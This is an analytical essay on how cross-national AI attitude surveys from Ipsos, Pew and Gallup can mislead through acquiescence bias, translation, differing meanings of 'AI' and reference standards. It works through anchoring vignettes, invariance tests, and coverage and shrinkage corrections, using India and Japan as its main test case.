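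Half the sample said they would trust a tool more because advertisers had influenced what it says, which is odd, but a habit of agreeing is not the only possible explanation. Some people may have pictured well-known brands supplying information about their own products, and may trust a brand more than an anonymous machine. Others may have thought the question was about a free app that carries adverts, and seen the adverts as a sign of an established business. A translator may have used a milder word for "influenced", closer to "supported". And affluent, online Indians who use a lot of advertising-funded services may mind advertisers less than Canadians do.

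Random clicking is not a good explanation. If people chose at random among the three answers (more, less or no change), only about a third would choose "more". Something must have drawn Indian respondents towards that answer, perhaps a misreading, a preference for whatever sounds positive or a real opinion. If the cause is a preference for the positive, it is broader than acquiescence, because the question has no statement to agree with, and it would appear in other question formats too.

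Ipsos has the individual answers, so it could check how much this matters by recalculating the excited and nervous figures for Indians who did not choose "more". A sharp fall in excitement would be a reason to distrust the 79%. Without that check, the 54% is a reason for caution about the Indian sample in general, but it does not prove that half of the sample was not paying attention.

### The case that the differences are real

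Ipsos interprets its results differently, as a tension between "wonder" and "worry". It reports that excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common worldwide and that often the same people feel both. On this view, the 42% or more of Indians who agreed with both statements answered truthfully. This is quite plausible. A translator whose work AI has made faster, and may soon make unnecessary, has good reason to be both excited and nervous. People in Gallup's test interviews also described mixed feelings.

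The best evidence that mixed feelings are common comes from a question with no statement to agree with. Poushter and colleagues asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. "Equally both" was the most common answer, with a median of 42%. A median of 34% were more concerned and 16% more excited.

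Countries differ on this question as well. Half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Only 10% of Americans were mainly excited, compared with 29% of Israelis, the highest share of any country Pew surveyed. So Americans' pessimism in the Ipsos survey is not an artefact of agree/disagree statements. Pew did not interview people in China, so it cannot confirm the Chinese optimism that Ipsos found. Ipsos also finds large differences between countries when it asks whether AI will make the economy better or worse, where both answers are equally easy to choose.

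A national habit of agreeing also cannot explain differences within countries. Among Israelis under 35, 46% were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. Women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned in many countries, and people who are online almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited. An online sample will therefore probably look more excited than the country's population.

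But the Pew question does not reproduce the gap between India and Japan. In each country, 16% were mainly excited. About 26% of respondents in India gave no answer. Among those who did answer, 22% in India and 16% in Japan were mainly excited, a difference of six points instead of the 32 in the raw Ipsos figures. In the same group, 74% in India and 72% in Japan were at least as excited as concerned. Some of the contrast with Ipsos comes from the different samples, and some may come from the year between the surveys. Still, the Pew results alone give no reason to think India is unusually excited about AI.

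The Pew question avoids the problem of people who agree with everything, but it is still affected by people who habitually choose the middle answer. Harzing found that Japanese respondents choose the middle of a scale more than anyone else. In the Pew survey, 55% of Japanese respondents chose "equally both", the second-highest share after South Korea's 61%. Some of them may be torn, some may not care much either way, and some may prefer the middle on principle.

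### What pollsters can do about it, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to ask people how good their understanding of AI is, from "very good" to "very poor", instead of whether they agree that they have a good understanding of it. This leaves no "agree" option to fall back on. The Melbourne team's questions about knowledge already work this way. If Ipsos switched, the new answers would not be comparable with those it has collected since 2022, but it could keep its trend by giving half the sample the old question for a year or two.

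New answer options have side effects, too. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asks people which of two opposite statements is more likely to be true and then how confident they are. Hill and Roberts consider this better than agree/disagree, but they found that the order of the confidence options affected responses. Among people who believed that Russia had tried to interfere in the 2016 election, 32% said they were "extremely" confident when that option was listed first and 24% when it was listed last.

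Answers to multiple-choice questions depend on which choices the researcher thinks to include. Hill and Roberts asked about a rumour that Barack Obama's health care law had created "death panels" to decide who deserved treatment. When they replaced the true/false question with a three-option one, about a fifth of the people who had endorsed the rumour picked a different false statement, that the law had nationalised health care. Across three rumours, neither format consistently produced lower belief.

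Reversing the wording for a random half of the sample keeps the old question for the other half, and it is the only remedy that directly measures the habit of agreeing. If 1,000 people are split into two halves of 500, each half has a margin of error of 4.4 points, but the average of the two has the same 3.1-point margin as the full sample. The estimate of the habit also has a margin of about 3.1 points, and the difference in habit between two countries has a margin of 4.4 points. If countries typically differ in this habit by about five points, a single question can barely detect the difference. A survey would need to reverse several questions and pool the results.

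It is also hard to write two statements that are true opposites. People can honestly agree with both "AI makes me excited" and "AI makes me nervous", because someone can feel both. The true opposite of the first is "AI does not make me excited", but excited people then have to disagree with a negative statement, and some will agree by mistake. Hill and Roberts checked whether badly matched opposites explained their result, but the bias was no smaller when the two statements differed only by the word "not".

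A balanced scale averages each person's answers to several statements, half of them favourable and half unfavourable, so a habit of agreeing raises the score on some items and lowers it on others. Psychologists routinely use balanced scales, but pollsters rarely can, because a client wants to know what share of the public agrees with one particular statement. Even researchers who could deal with the problem often neglect it. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* argues that political scientists frequently overlook it, and 27 of the 28 studies of false beliefs that Hill and Roberts reviewed used agree/disagree, yes/no or true/false questions.

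In a later study, Harzing found that having people rank answers in order of preference eliminated differences in response style, while moving from a five-point to a seven-point scale did little about differences in how readily people agree. Pew's question about excitement and concern is in effect a ranking of two feelings, with ties allowed. Asking people to rank how well they understand AI, inflation, vaccines and climate change would show whether people in a country feel more sure of their understanding of AI than of the other subjects. It could not show whether they understand any of the four, because a person who knows nothing about them can still put them in order.

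The most elaborate remedy is statistical. Analysts use each person's answers to many unrelated questions to estimate their tendency to agree, or to choose the middle or the ends of a scale, and then remove the effect of that tendency from the answer they care about. This needs dozens of suitable questions, which a short AI survey does not contain. A cruder version subtracts each country's average level of agreement across the whole survey. If nearly all the statements are favourable to AI, a country where people like AI will have a high average, and the correction will remove real enthusiasm along with the habit of agreeing. Some psychologists object to any such correction because they think a readiness to agree is part of a culture and belongs in the comparison.

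## Checking that the questions mean the same in each language

Every correction for a habit of agreeing assumes that people in different countries answered the same question, but they may not have. A translator may have picked a stronger or weaker word than the English one. People in one country may think of chatbots when they hear "artificial intelligence", while people in another think of robots. Even people who understand every word the same way may disagree about how much someone must know before their understanding counts as "good". A better translation can fix a badly chosen word but not a difference in standards, so it helps to check for each problem separately.

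### Translating the questions

A small difference in the strength of a word can change a survey result a lot. Suppose that 72% of people in a country agree that they have a "good" understanding of AI, and that confidence across the country follows a bell curve. If the translator had chosen a word closer to "thorough", and this raised the confidence needed to agree by 0.3 standard deviations, only 61% would agree, even though people's knowledge and confidence were the same.

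The clearest published examples come from surveys on other subjects. In *Overview*, a chapter of guidelines for surveys in several languages, Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) describe five surveys in which people in China, Germany, Sweden and the United States rated their own health. Translators had rendered the answer "fair" inconsistently, which changed how answers were distributed across the scale. In the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs, many translated terms had different associations from the English ones. New translations in later rounds also made it impossible to follow trends in some countries, and the same could happen to a yearly AI survey if someone improves the wording between rounds.

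There is little evidence about AI questions, and no published study seems to have tested whether "good understanding", "excited" or "nervous" has the same force in Japanese, Hindi and English. The Ipsos pair of statements may be hard to translate into German, because an everyday word for "excited", *aufgeregt*, can also mean "nervous". Using it would blur the two feelings that Ipsos wants to separate.

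The traditional check is back translation, in which a second translator translates the text back into English and the researchers compare it with the original. Mohler and colleagues no longer recommend it. One weakness is that it can confirm that the words match without showing how respondents understand them. For example, the European Social Survey asked people how often they use "herbal remedies" for a health problem, and one country's version used its word for "phytotherapy". An independent assessor judged the translation correct, though most people probably would not have understood it. Back translation would have missed the problem if the translator knew the term and turned it back into "herbal remedies". In another country, the literal word for "employees" covered only office staff, so the team used two words, for employees and workers. Back translation would have missed this problem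 too, because the literal word would have come back as "employees".

The guidelines instead recommend a team procedure called TRAPD, for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Two translators work independently, then go through the questionnaire line by line with a reviewer and usually specialists in the survey's subject. Together they settle on the best version, which is often neither of the originals. An adjudicator makes the final decisions. The team tests the result on members of the public and keeps notes throughout so that later users can see which compromises it made. For the Ipsos statement, one translator might write "I understand well what AI is" and the other "I have a good knowledge of AI". The team would then have to decide whether the English sentence is about grasping an idea or knowing facts, a choice that a single translator might make without noticing.

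Each language version should also be translated from the original. A Catalan version translated from the Spanish one, for instance, would carry over any mistakes in the Spanish. Mohler and colleagues argue against saving money on translation, because it costs little compared with the rest of a survey.

At least one AI survey took considerable care over translation. In *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) describe a survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, which Google and Ipsos ran in July 2019. The researchers changed English wording that a specialist agency said would be hard to translate. They also settled the translation of key terms and answer scales in each language before Ipsos's teams and outside firms translated the rest, and then reviewed the results in several rounds. By contrast, Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial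 Intelligence across Europe*, say only that professional translators or native speakers produced the versions for their eight countries.

A pollster who is unsure between two translations could give each to a random half of the sample. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is about six points, so the test can detect a large difference between the translations but may miss a small one.

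### What people take "AI" to mean

Even a perfect translation of "artificial intelligence" can make people think of different things. In November and December 2025, before Gallup added AI questions to its World Poll, local interviewers tested drafts on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, including both people who used AI and people who did not. The interviewers asked them how they understood each question and how they reached their answers.

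When the interviewers asked what AI meant, without prompting, people generally talked about chatbots. According to Lau and Nugroho, they often left out search tools, smart home devices and the systems businesses use to make predictions. Some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT", even when they meant another tool.

Someone who thinks AI means ChatGPT and uses it every day has good reason to say they understand AI. They might say they don't if they also counted the software that decides whether they get a loan. If self-rated understanding has risen since 2022, some of the rise could come from people narrowing their idea of AI to a product they know, though nobody seems to have measured this.

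Gallup tried to give everyone the same starting point by defining AI. An abstract definition, which described AI as enabling computers to "do things that usually require human thinking", confused people more than it helped. Gallup therefore chose a definition that lists uses and names specific tools, and it changes the examples from country to country to keep the meaning similar. This definition leads people to think of chatbots and image generators, so Gallup's figures don't compare well with those from surveys that count facial recognition or social media feeds as AI.

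Scantamburlo and colleagues opened their 2021 survey of 4,006 Europeans with a similarly abstract definition, describing systems that perform tasks that "usually require intelligence". Respondents rated their knowledge of AI as low. The definition may have made AI sound remote, but the survey also took place more than a year before ChatGPT was released, so we can't tell how much the wording mattered.

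Kelley and colleagues left AI undefined because people meet the term without a definition in everyday life. In a 2018 pilot with 1,300 Americans, they had tried the survey with and without a definition and got similar answers. That is somewhat reassuring, but the pilot took place in one country, before most people had used a chatbot. A definition could still matter when comparing Americans with people who start with a different idea of AI.

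Gallup's draft also asked whether AI made people feel "more hopeful or more worried" about the future, and many refused to choose. An Indian woman described herself as "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African business owner who called ChatGPT his fifteenth employee was proud of it, uneasy about jobs and afraid of what it might do. A British participant was not worried personally but was worried for people starting their careers. Others felt differently about AI now than about AI in the future. Gallup replaced the question with the separate yes/no questions about feelings. These let people report mixed feelings, but the answers may be skewed by some people's habit of saying yes.

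Gallup changed other questions too after the interviews. "Daily" covered both people who use AI once a day and people who use it constantly, and the two groups felt quite differently about AI, so Gallup split the category. It also decided to ask for opinions from people who know of AI but don't use it, because many gave thoughtful answers. One Indian non-user explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data.

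Forty-eight interviews can show that a question fails, but they are too few to measure how often. Lau and Nugroho say Gallup will monitor whether its definition produces comparable answers across World Poll countries.

### Different standards for the same answer

People can also understand a question the same way but judge themselves by different standards. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Kerala has the highest life expectancy and literacy of any Indian state, but its people report the most illness. People in Bihar, who live shorter lives and have poor medical care, report the least. Americans report the same illnesses at even higher rates than people in Kerala. Judged by self-reports alone, Bihar would seem the healthiest of the three.

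One source of such differences is that people judge themselves against those around them. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) call this the reference-group effect in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (A Likert scale is a row of answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".) Suppose men average 173 cm in one country and 183 cm in another. A man of 175 cm in the first will feel slightly tall, and a man of 180 cm in the second will feel slightly short, so their answers to "Are you tall?" will wrongly suggest that the first man is taller.

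Heine and colleagues tested the idea on a common belief about culture, that North Americans see themselves more as independent individuals and East Asians more as members of a group. Fourteen academic specialists on Japan agreed with this on all 23 statements of a standard questionnaire. But only 42 of 76 published comparisons of self-ratings went in the expected direction, hardly more than the 38 or so expected by chance.

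The team then gave the questionnaire to 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. The expected difference was weak when people rated themselves without a stated comparison, strong when they compared themselves with people in the other country, and reversed when they compared themselves with their compatriots. A further study found clearer differences between groups living in the same country, such as Canadians of European and Asian descent, than between Canada and Japan as a whole. The specialists could share a stereotype, but that would not easily explain the last result, because nobody in that study had to compare themselves with a foreign group.

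Japan comes first for having heard a lot about AI and last for claiming to understand it, which may be partly because people judge their understanding against that of the people around them. A Japanese office worker whose colleagues all talk about AI might call their own understanding poor, while someone who knew as much in a country where few people had heard of AI might call theirs good.

But comparison with compatriots probably can't explain Japan's position by itself. If people only compared themselves with typical compatriots, about the same share would rate themselves highly in every country, just as about half of men everywhere are taller than the typical man in their country. That would hide Japan's lead in awareness without putting Japan last. For Japan to rank last, Japanese people would also have to be more modest, be less willing to agree with survey statements, or compare themselves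 with the best-informed people they know.

*What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* criticises the reference-group effect using two large international surveys in which people rated their own social and economic status. People in richer countries rated themselves considerably higher, which would not happen if people compared themselves only with their neighbours. The paper concludes that researchers can take such differences more or less at face value.

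That is good evidence about status, but it may not carry over to AI. People see foreign wealth on television and when they travel, but they have little idea how much the average foreigner knows about AI. Heine and colleagues also never claimed that people judge themselves only by comparison with others. And the country figures for AI are very different from those for status. In the Ipsos and Pew surveys of 2025, claimed understanding was lower in countries where more people had heard a lot about AI.

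### Anchoring the scale with an imaginary person

King and colleagues proposed a way to measure people's standards and then remove their effect. Respondents rate themselves and also rate imaginary people in short descriptions, called anchoring vignettes. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so if two respondents rate the same imaginary person differently, they must be using the scale differently.

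They tried this in 2002 with 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. They asked how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them, with five answers from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Respondents then answered the same question for five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. Alison, who had the most say, backed an opposition candidate likely to win and fix the problem. Moses, who had the least, could not vote, believed nobody in government cared, and suffered in silence.

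On the raw answers, Chinese respondents claimed more say than Mexicans, who had recently voted their ruling party out of office. Adjusting the answers reversed the order. In a model that also allowed for age, sex and education, the Chinese respondents went from 0.67 standard deviations above the Mexicans to 0.36 below them. Forty per cent of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves as having less say than Moses. Chinese respondents had chosen higher answers than Mexicans because they set a much lower bar for having "a little" or "some" say.

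A vignette for AI could read:

> Mina uses a chatbot most days to write emails. She knows that it sometimes makes things up, so she checks any facts it gives her. She could not explain how it produces its answers.

The interviewer first asks "How good is your understanding of artificial intelligence?" and then "How good is Mina's?", offering the same four answers each time. Suppose the survey produces these results in two invented countries.

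| Answer | Country C, about themselves | Country D, about themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 10% | 25% |
| Good | 35% | 50% |
| Fair | 35% | 20% |
| Poor | 20% | 5% |

A headline would report that 75% of people in D have a good understanding of AI, against 45% in C. Now suppose that everyone in C rates Mina's understanding as "fair" and everyone in D rates it as "good". Then 45% of people in C rate themselves above Mina (those who chose "good" or "very good"), compared with 25% in D (those who chose "very good"). The share who rate themselves at least equal to her is 80% in C and 75% in D, so C is ahead on both measures.

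In a real survey, people within a country would disagree about Mina, so the analyst would compare each person's two answers. Someone who rated herself "fair" and Mina "poor" would count as above Mina. With one vignette, there are three possible positions (below, level and above), and with five there are eleven. King and colleagues found that two or three well-chosen descriptions bring most of the benefit, and a pollster can save time by putting them to only part of the sample. Agree/disagree answers would work badly because many people would give the same answer for Mina as for themselves, and the analyst couldn't tell who ranked higher.

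Asking people directly whether they understand AI better than Mina does would shorten the procedure, but *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* describes experiments in which combining the two ratings in this way made the answers less consistent and less informative.

The first of the method's two assumptions is that people use the scale in the same way for themselves and for Mina. This would fail if they flattered themselves but not her. Kelley and colleagues warn that online panels in India are unusually prone to giving socially desirable answers, so the assumption could well fail there. A habit of choosing middle answers, like the one found in Japan, is less of a problem if it affects both ratings.

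The other assumption is that everyone understands the description in the same way. If people in one country think of AI as robots, they will learn little about Mina's understanding of AI from her skill with a chatbot. King and colleagues met a similar problem when considering a vignette about someone who could run 20 km. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar, and so less healthy than someone who could run only 5 km.

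The best evidence that the adjustment works comes from eyesight, which can be tested objectively. King and colleagues asked 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia to rate their own eyesight. They gave vignettes to a random half and an eye chart test to a random half. Self-ratings showed no real difference between the countries, but the Chinese respondents did considerably worse on the eye chart. After adjustment with the vignettes, the self-ratings showed a gap in the same direction, of 0.46 standard deviations.

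None of the large AI surveys appears to use anchoring vignettes. Even if one did, the results would show only how people rate their own knowledge, since someone can sincerely believe they know more than the person in a vignette and be wrong.

### Testing for measurement invariance

Vignettes need extra questions. When a survey already asks several questions about the same thing, researchers can test whether those questions behave alike in every country, a property called measurement invariance. The usual model treats each answer as a result of something that the researcher cannot see directly, such as how well a person feels they understand AI. For one question in one country,

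$$\text{average answer} = \tau + \lambda \times \text{average understanding}$$

The loading λ is how much the answer rises when understanding rises by one step. The intercept τ is the answer people at the zero point of the understanding scale would give. Researchers test for invariance at three levels, each stricter than the last.

| Level | What must match across countries | What researchers may then compare |
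|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | The structure of the answers |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Relationships, such as whether users feel better informed |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Averages, and so rankings of countries |

*Stigma of Mental Illness in Germans and Turkish Immigrants in Germany* sets out these levels. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) explains that partial scalar invariance, in which only some of the intercepts match, can be enough for comparing averages when researchers use the underlying quantity instead of the raw scores.

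This test requires more than one question. If people in country C average 3.6 on a five-step question and people in D average 3.2, the gap of 0.4 could come from a difference in understanding, a difference in intercepts or a mixture of the two, and one pair of averages cannot separate them. But if four questions have the same loading, and C is 0.4 ahead on three of them and 0.2 behind on the fourth, no single difference in understanding can produce all four gaps, so at least one question must work differently in the two countries. The Melbourne team's four questions about knowledge could be tested this way, but the Ipsos statement on its own could not.

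Invariance tests detect a question that is out of line with the others, but they miss a habit that shifts all the answers by the same amount. If people in C added 0.4 to every answer out of optimism, for example, all four gaps would be equal, the questions would pass the test, and a researcher would conclude that people in C understand AI better.

Few researchers seem to have run the test on AI questions across countries. Without it, the safest findings are those that hold within each country. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey from January 2026 that asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries, and national differences in standards would be unlikely to produce the same result nine times. Ranking the countries by average support is riskier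 because it assumes that the six questions work the same way in every country.

There is also little evidence on AI literacy scales. Researchers have revalidated the AI Literacy Scale in Turkish, but Lintner notes that nobody had directly validated it across cultures. The test in *Adaptation and Psychometric Properties of an Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence Scale (AIAS-4)* compared male and female nurses in Peru, not countries. Scantamburlo and colleagues pooled their eight countries when they checked how their questions fit together, so the check could not show whether one country differed from the rest. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI in 24 countries, includes several checks on comparability but states that they do not establish "language invariance".

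A ranking can still be useful when a survey fails an invariance test. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalysed a survey of 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions about how trustworthy they find scientists. Scalar invariance failed, so they used a method called alignment, which adjusts for questions that work differently in different places. They could apply it to only two of the four parts of the scale. Of the 68 places, 62 changed rank, typically by three positions and in one case by fifteen, but the new order correlated at 0.97 with the old one.

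Most of that movement came from dropping half the scale. When Yang and Ma compared rankings from the same two parts with and without the adjustment, the typical change was one position. The choice of questions therefore mattered more than the correction, and a ranking of countries could be roughly right even though the difference between tenth and thirteenth place is unreliable. Yang and Ma report that some researchers consider the problem overstated, while others argue that its effects are hard to tell from real differences between countries. Their own results partly support both sides, but trust in scientists may be an easier case than AI, because people have had longer to form an idea of what a scientist is.

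Questions about concrete experiences seem to be more comparable across countries. In *The Water Insecurity Experiences (WISE) Scales*, the questions met or came close to the usual thresholds for scalar invariance in Gallup World Poll data from 4,928 people in Australia, Bangladesh, Brazil, Uganda and the United States. A pollster could similarly ask how many times someone used a chatbot last week, or whether they have ever caught one making a mistake. The answers would not measure understanding, but people in different countries could give them without having to decide what counts as a "good" understanding.

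## Discounting a country's figures step by step

Anyone with a published survey in hand has to work with the questions that the pollster asked. Several faults usually affect the same figure, so the practical problem is to work out how much of a difference between two countries remains after allowing for all of them. It helps to write the difference as a sum:

$$\text{observed gap} = \text{true gap} + \text{coverage} + \text{overclaiming} + \text{agreeing} + \text{meaning}$$

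The true gap is the difference between the two countries in the share of all adults who would meet one fixed standard of understanding AI. Each other term is the number of points a fault adds to one country's figure minus the number it adds to the other's. If a habit of agreeing adds eight points in both countries, its term is zero, even though both figures are too high.

Chance adds error too. Ipsos puts the precision of its online polls at 3.5 points either way for 1,000 people, so the gap between two such samples has a margin of about 5 points either way (3.5 × √2).

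India and Japan make a good test because the gap between their figures is large, at 34 points. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 82% of respondents in India and 48% in Japan agreed that they have a good understanding of AI.

### Sizing the terms

Each term has some kind of evidence that could size it. Where a survey has none, an honest correction is a range.

| Term | Evidence that can size it | What to assume without it |
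|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Internet use and awareness, from a survey that also reached people offline | At one extreme, the people missed would answer like the sample; at the other, they would all say no |
| Overclaiming | Made-up terms in the same questionnaire | A difference of 0 to 0.4 standard deviations |
| Agreeing | Reversed wording for half the sample | A difference of 0 to 10 points |
| Meaning | Vignettes, or two translations tested side by side | 0.3 standard deviations in either direction |

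The allowances in the last column are rough, and anyone with better evidence should replace them. The 0.4 for overclaiming is about the gap between American and Scottish students in PISA. The ten points for agreeing are made up of about five for the country, the difference Hill and Roberts found between their Chinese and American samples, and about five for the quality of the panel, as in the experiment by Cruz and colleagues. The 0.3 for meaning is a guess at the effect of a slightly stronger or weaker word, which nobody has measured for AI questions.

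Ipsos published no evidence for estimating the effects of overclaiming, readiness to agree, or differences in how people interpret the question in India and Japan, so all three need the allowances. Japanese students overclaimed little in PISA, and India did not take part in that round. If Indians overclaim more than the Japanese by 0.4 standard deviations, removing the difference lowers India's 82% to about 70%, so overclaiming could account for 0 to 12 points of the gap between the countries. Readiness to agree could account for another 0 to 10 points, assuming the Japanese agree less readily. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations would move Japan's 48% to 36% or 60%, so differences in interpretation could widen or narrow the gap by 12 points.

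Subtracting the midpoints of these ranges, which are 6, 5 and 0, cuts India's lead from 34 points to 23. If all three terms were at the same end of their ranges, the lead would be 0 or 46. If they varied independently, combining them in the usual way would give √(6² + 5² + 12²), or about 14 points either way, so the lead would be between 9 and 37. The terms may not be independent, because confident people could be readier both to agree and to overclaim, so the range should probably be somewhat wider.

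So the affluent, online Indians whom Ipsos interviewed probably understand AI better by a common standard than the online Japanese, though the size of their lead is very uncertain. Whether they lead at all depends on how much we allow for people meaning different things by the same answer. On a bell curve, the difference between 82% and 48% is about 0.97 standard deviations. When King and colleagues used vignettes to adjust Chinese and Mexican answers, the gap between the two countries moved by 1.03, which would be enough to remove India's lead.

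### Adding the people Ipsos missed

Correcting for coverage last makes sense because the other corrections apply to the people who answered. If ten points of India's 82% came from a habit of agreeing, removing them would lower the estimate for all Indian adults by less than five points, since over half of those adults would probably not have claimed to understand AI.

Online surveys still cannot reach many Indians. In Pew Research Center's *Most adults across 24 countries are online at least several times a day*, a median of 9% of adults did not use the internet in 2025. EMARKETER's *The new attention economy* puts the share at about a third of adults in India and 14% in Japan. Awareness of AI also helps in judging how far to discount a country's figures. Poushter and colleagues found that 46% of Indians had heard at least a little about AI and 14% had heard a lot, compared with 89% and 53%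 of the Japanese.

The table applies four assumptions about the people outside the Ipsos samples, without the other three corrections.

| Assumption | India | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| People outside the sample would answer like those in it | 82% | 48% |
| People offline would all disagree, and everyone online would answer like the sample | 55% | 41% |
| Only people who have heard of AI would agree, at the same rate as the sample | 38% | 43% |
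| The people who have heard a lot about AI are the ones who understand it | 14% | 53% |

Each figure in the third row is the Ipsos share multiplied by the share who have heard of AI, so India's is 0.82 × 0.46 and Japan's is 0.48 × 0.89. The fourth row uses Pew's figures alone. India leads by 34 points in the first row and 14 in the second, but Japan leads by 5 in the third and 39 in the fourth.

The share of people who have heard of AI at all is a fairly safe ceiling on the share who understand it. There are probably few exceptions, such as a farmer who uses a voice assistant skilfully without knowing it is called AI. The share who have heard "a lot" is a much worse ceiling, because people can hear a great deal about AI without understanding it. The fourth row therefore shows how much the result can change, and is not a serious estimate of understanding.

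The third row also relies on the assumption, generous to India, that Indians who have heard of AI but are outside the affluent, online group would agree as often as people inside it. If the 14% who had heard a lot agreed at 82%, and the 32% who had heard a little agreed half as often, the national figure would be 25%.

Another 19% of Indians gave Pew no answer about awareness, and the third row counts them as unaware. Leaving them out would raise awareness to 57% and the estimate to 47%, slightly ahead of Japan. But Poushter and colleagues note that Indians aged 50 and over were less likely to answer than those under 35, and older people have usually heard less about AI. The better guess is therefore that most of the 19% were unaware.

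For Japan, the multiplication may remove the same people twice. Nearly everyone in the affluent Indian sample had probably heard of AI, so scaling India's figure down accounts for people Ipsos missed. The Japanese sample was meant to represent all adults under 75, so it probably included some people who had never heard of AI and had already said they did not understand it. If so, Japan's 48% needs little or no scaling, and the fair range is 43% to 48%.

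The remaining problem is the year between the surveys. Pew interviewed people in early 2025, and Lippert reports that Pew's 2026 survey found growing awareness of AI. If awareness in India had reached 52% by the time of the 2026 Ipsos survey, only six points above Pew's earlier figure, India's estimate would match Japan's 43%. Using the 2025 Ipsos figures removes the gap in time and still puts India below Japan, with 31% against 36%. But the difference is only five points, and the 2025 Ipsos sample was less affluent than the 2026 one.

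India's lead of 34 points therefore does not hold for the two adult populations. The evidence is too weak to say which country has more people who would claim to understand AI, let alone more who do. Nor can we conclude that Japan is slightly ahead, because the order depends on an assumption that nobody can check. Affluent Indians online claim to understand AI far more often than Japanese people online, but this finding cannot be extended to all Indians.

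### Shrinking a figure towards the average

Most countries have no second survey to compare with, and guesses about four separate terms are hard to defend. Statisticians have a simpler tool for this situation, called shrinkage, which moves every country's figure part of the way towards the average:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average} + w \times (\text{figure} - \text{average})$$

Here *w* is the proportion of the variation between countries' figures that reflects real differences. If *w* is 1, the figures stay as they are, and if it is 0, every country gets the average. With *w* = 0.5 and the 2026 average of 72%, India's 82% becomes 77% and Japan's 48% becomes 60%, so the gap falls from 34 points to 17. The extremes should move most, because a country at the top of a table is likely to be there partly through errors that happened to push its figure up.

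In principle, comparing two surveys can give *w*. If both measure the same thing equally well and their errors are unrelated, their figures correlate only because of real differences between countries, and the correlation equals *w*. If one survey measures it better than the other, the correlation equals √(*w*₁ × *w*₂), where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the values of *w* for each survey.

The two surveys need to have different weaknesses. Across the 30 countries that Ipsos lists for both years, the shares claiming a good understanding of AI in 2024 and 2025 correlate at 0.90. Using that as *w* would leave India at 81%. But both rounds used the same statement, so if India's respondents are readier to agree than Japan's, they were probably readier in both years. The correlation shows that the ranking isn't due to chance alone, but it is very weak evidence that the ranking reflects understanding.

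Comparing Ipsos with the Melbourne survey would have a similar flaw, because two surveys that leave out the same people can agree closely and both be wrong. Gillespie and colleagues, who ran the Melbourne survey, also questioned people online and found emerging economies ahead on self-rated knowledge. Stanford HAI points out that their Nigerian respondents, for instance, were more urban and better educated than the country's population.

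A knowledge test gives a better comparison because its scores can stand in for what people actually know. *w* is then the square of the correlation between claimed knowledge and test scores. The best large example is the PISA questions about mathematics, where the correlation across countries was 0.13 before correcting for claims to know made-up concepts and 0.66 after. This makes *w* about 0.02 for the raw claims and 0.44 for the corrected ones. If claims about AI behave like claims about mathematics, a *w* of 0.5 is too high for an uncorrected survey such as the Ipsos one.

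The correlation between Ipsos's 2026 figures and Pew's, about −0.7, cannot be a value of *w*, because *w* is a proportion and cannot be negative. Using it anyway would give India 65% and Japan 89%, because the formula would treat a higher claimed understanding as evidence of a lower real one. A negative correlation means that at least one of the assumptions is false. Awareness and understanding may be different things, so that a country can have much of one and little of the other. Or the errors may be linked. In a poor country, fewer people have heard of AI, which lowers the Pew figure, while an online panel reaches only the better-off, which raises the Ipsos figure.

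The negative correlation therefore removes one of the few available reasons to think *w* is high, though it does not prove that *w* is zero. Without other evidence, a range of 0 to 0.5 for *w* seems reasonable. That puts India between 72% and 77% and Japan between 60% and 72%.

These estimates are still far above the 38% and 43% in the third row of the table. Shrinkage moves countries closer together but cannot lower their average, which is too high if most samples miss people who have never heard of AI. The estimates also depend on which average is the target. In 2025, the 17 countries whose samples Ipsos considered representative of adults under 75 averaged 63%, while the 12 with better-connected samples averaged 74%. With *w* = 0.5, Japan's 41% that year becomes 54% when shrunk toward the average for all 30 countries, and 52% when shrunk toward the average for the 17. The average for the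 17 is the more sensible target, because Ipsos reached people in those countries in a similar way to Japan.

### Levels, rankings and changes over time

How much to discount a figure depends on its use. A claim about a country's level, such as "82% of Indians understand AI", needs the largest discount because every fault in the survey affects it in full, including faults that affect all countries equally. As an estimate for all Indian adults, 82% may be more than double the true share.

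A ranking needs less discounting, because a fault that adds the same number of points to every country's figure doesn't change the order. But countries are often so close together that small differences in the faults can change their order. In 2025, 12 of the 30 countries in the Ipsos survey were between 64% and 70%. Several of those samples had only about 500 people, for which Ipsos gives a precision of plus or minus five points. Chile rose from joint 16th in 2024 to joint 5th in 2025, and Chileans are unlikely to have learned that much more than everyone else in a year.

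Sorting countries into a few broad groups is safer than ranking them, especially when their samples cover a similar share of the population. When the samples differ, even a country's place at the top or bottom of a table may be unreliable, as the Indian case shows.

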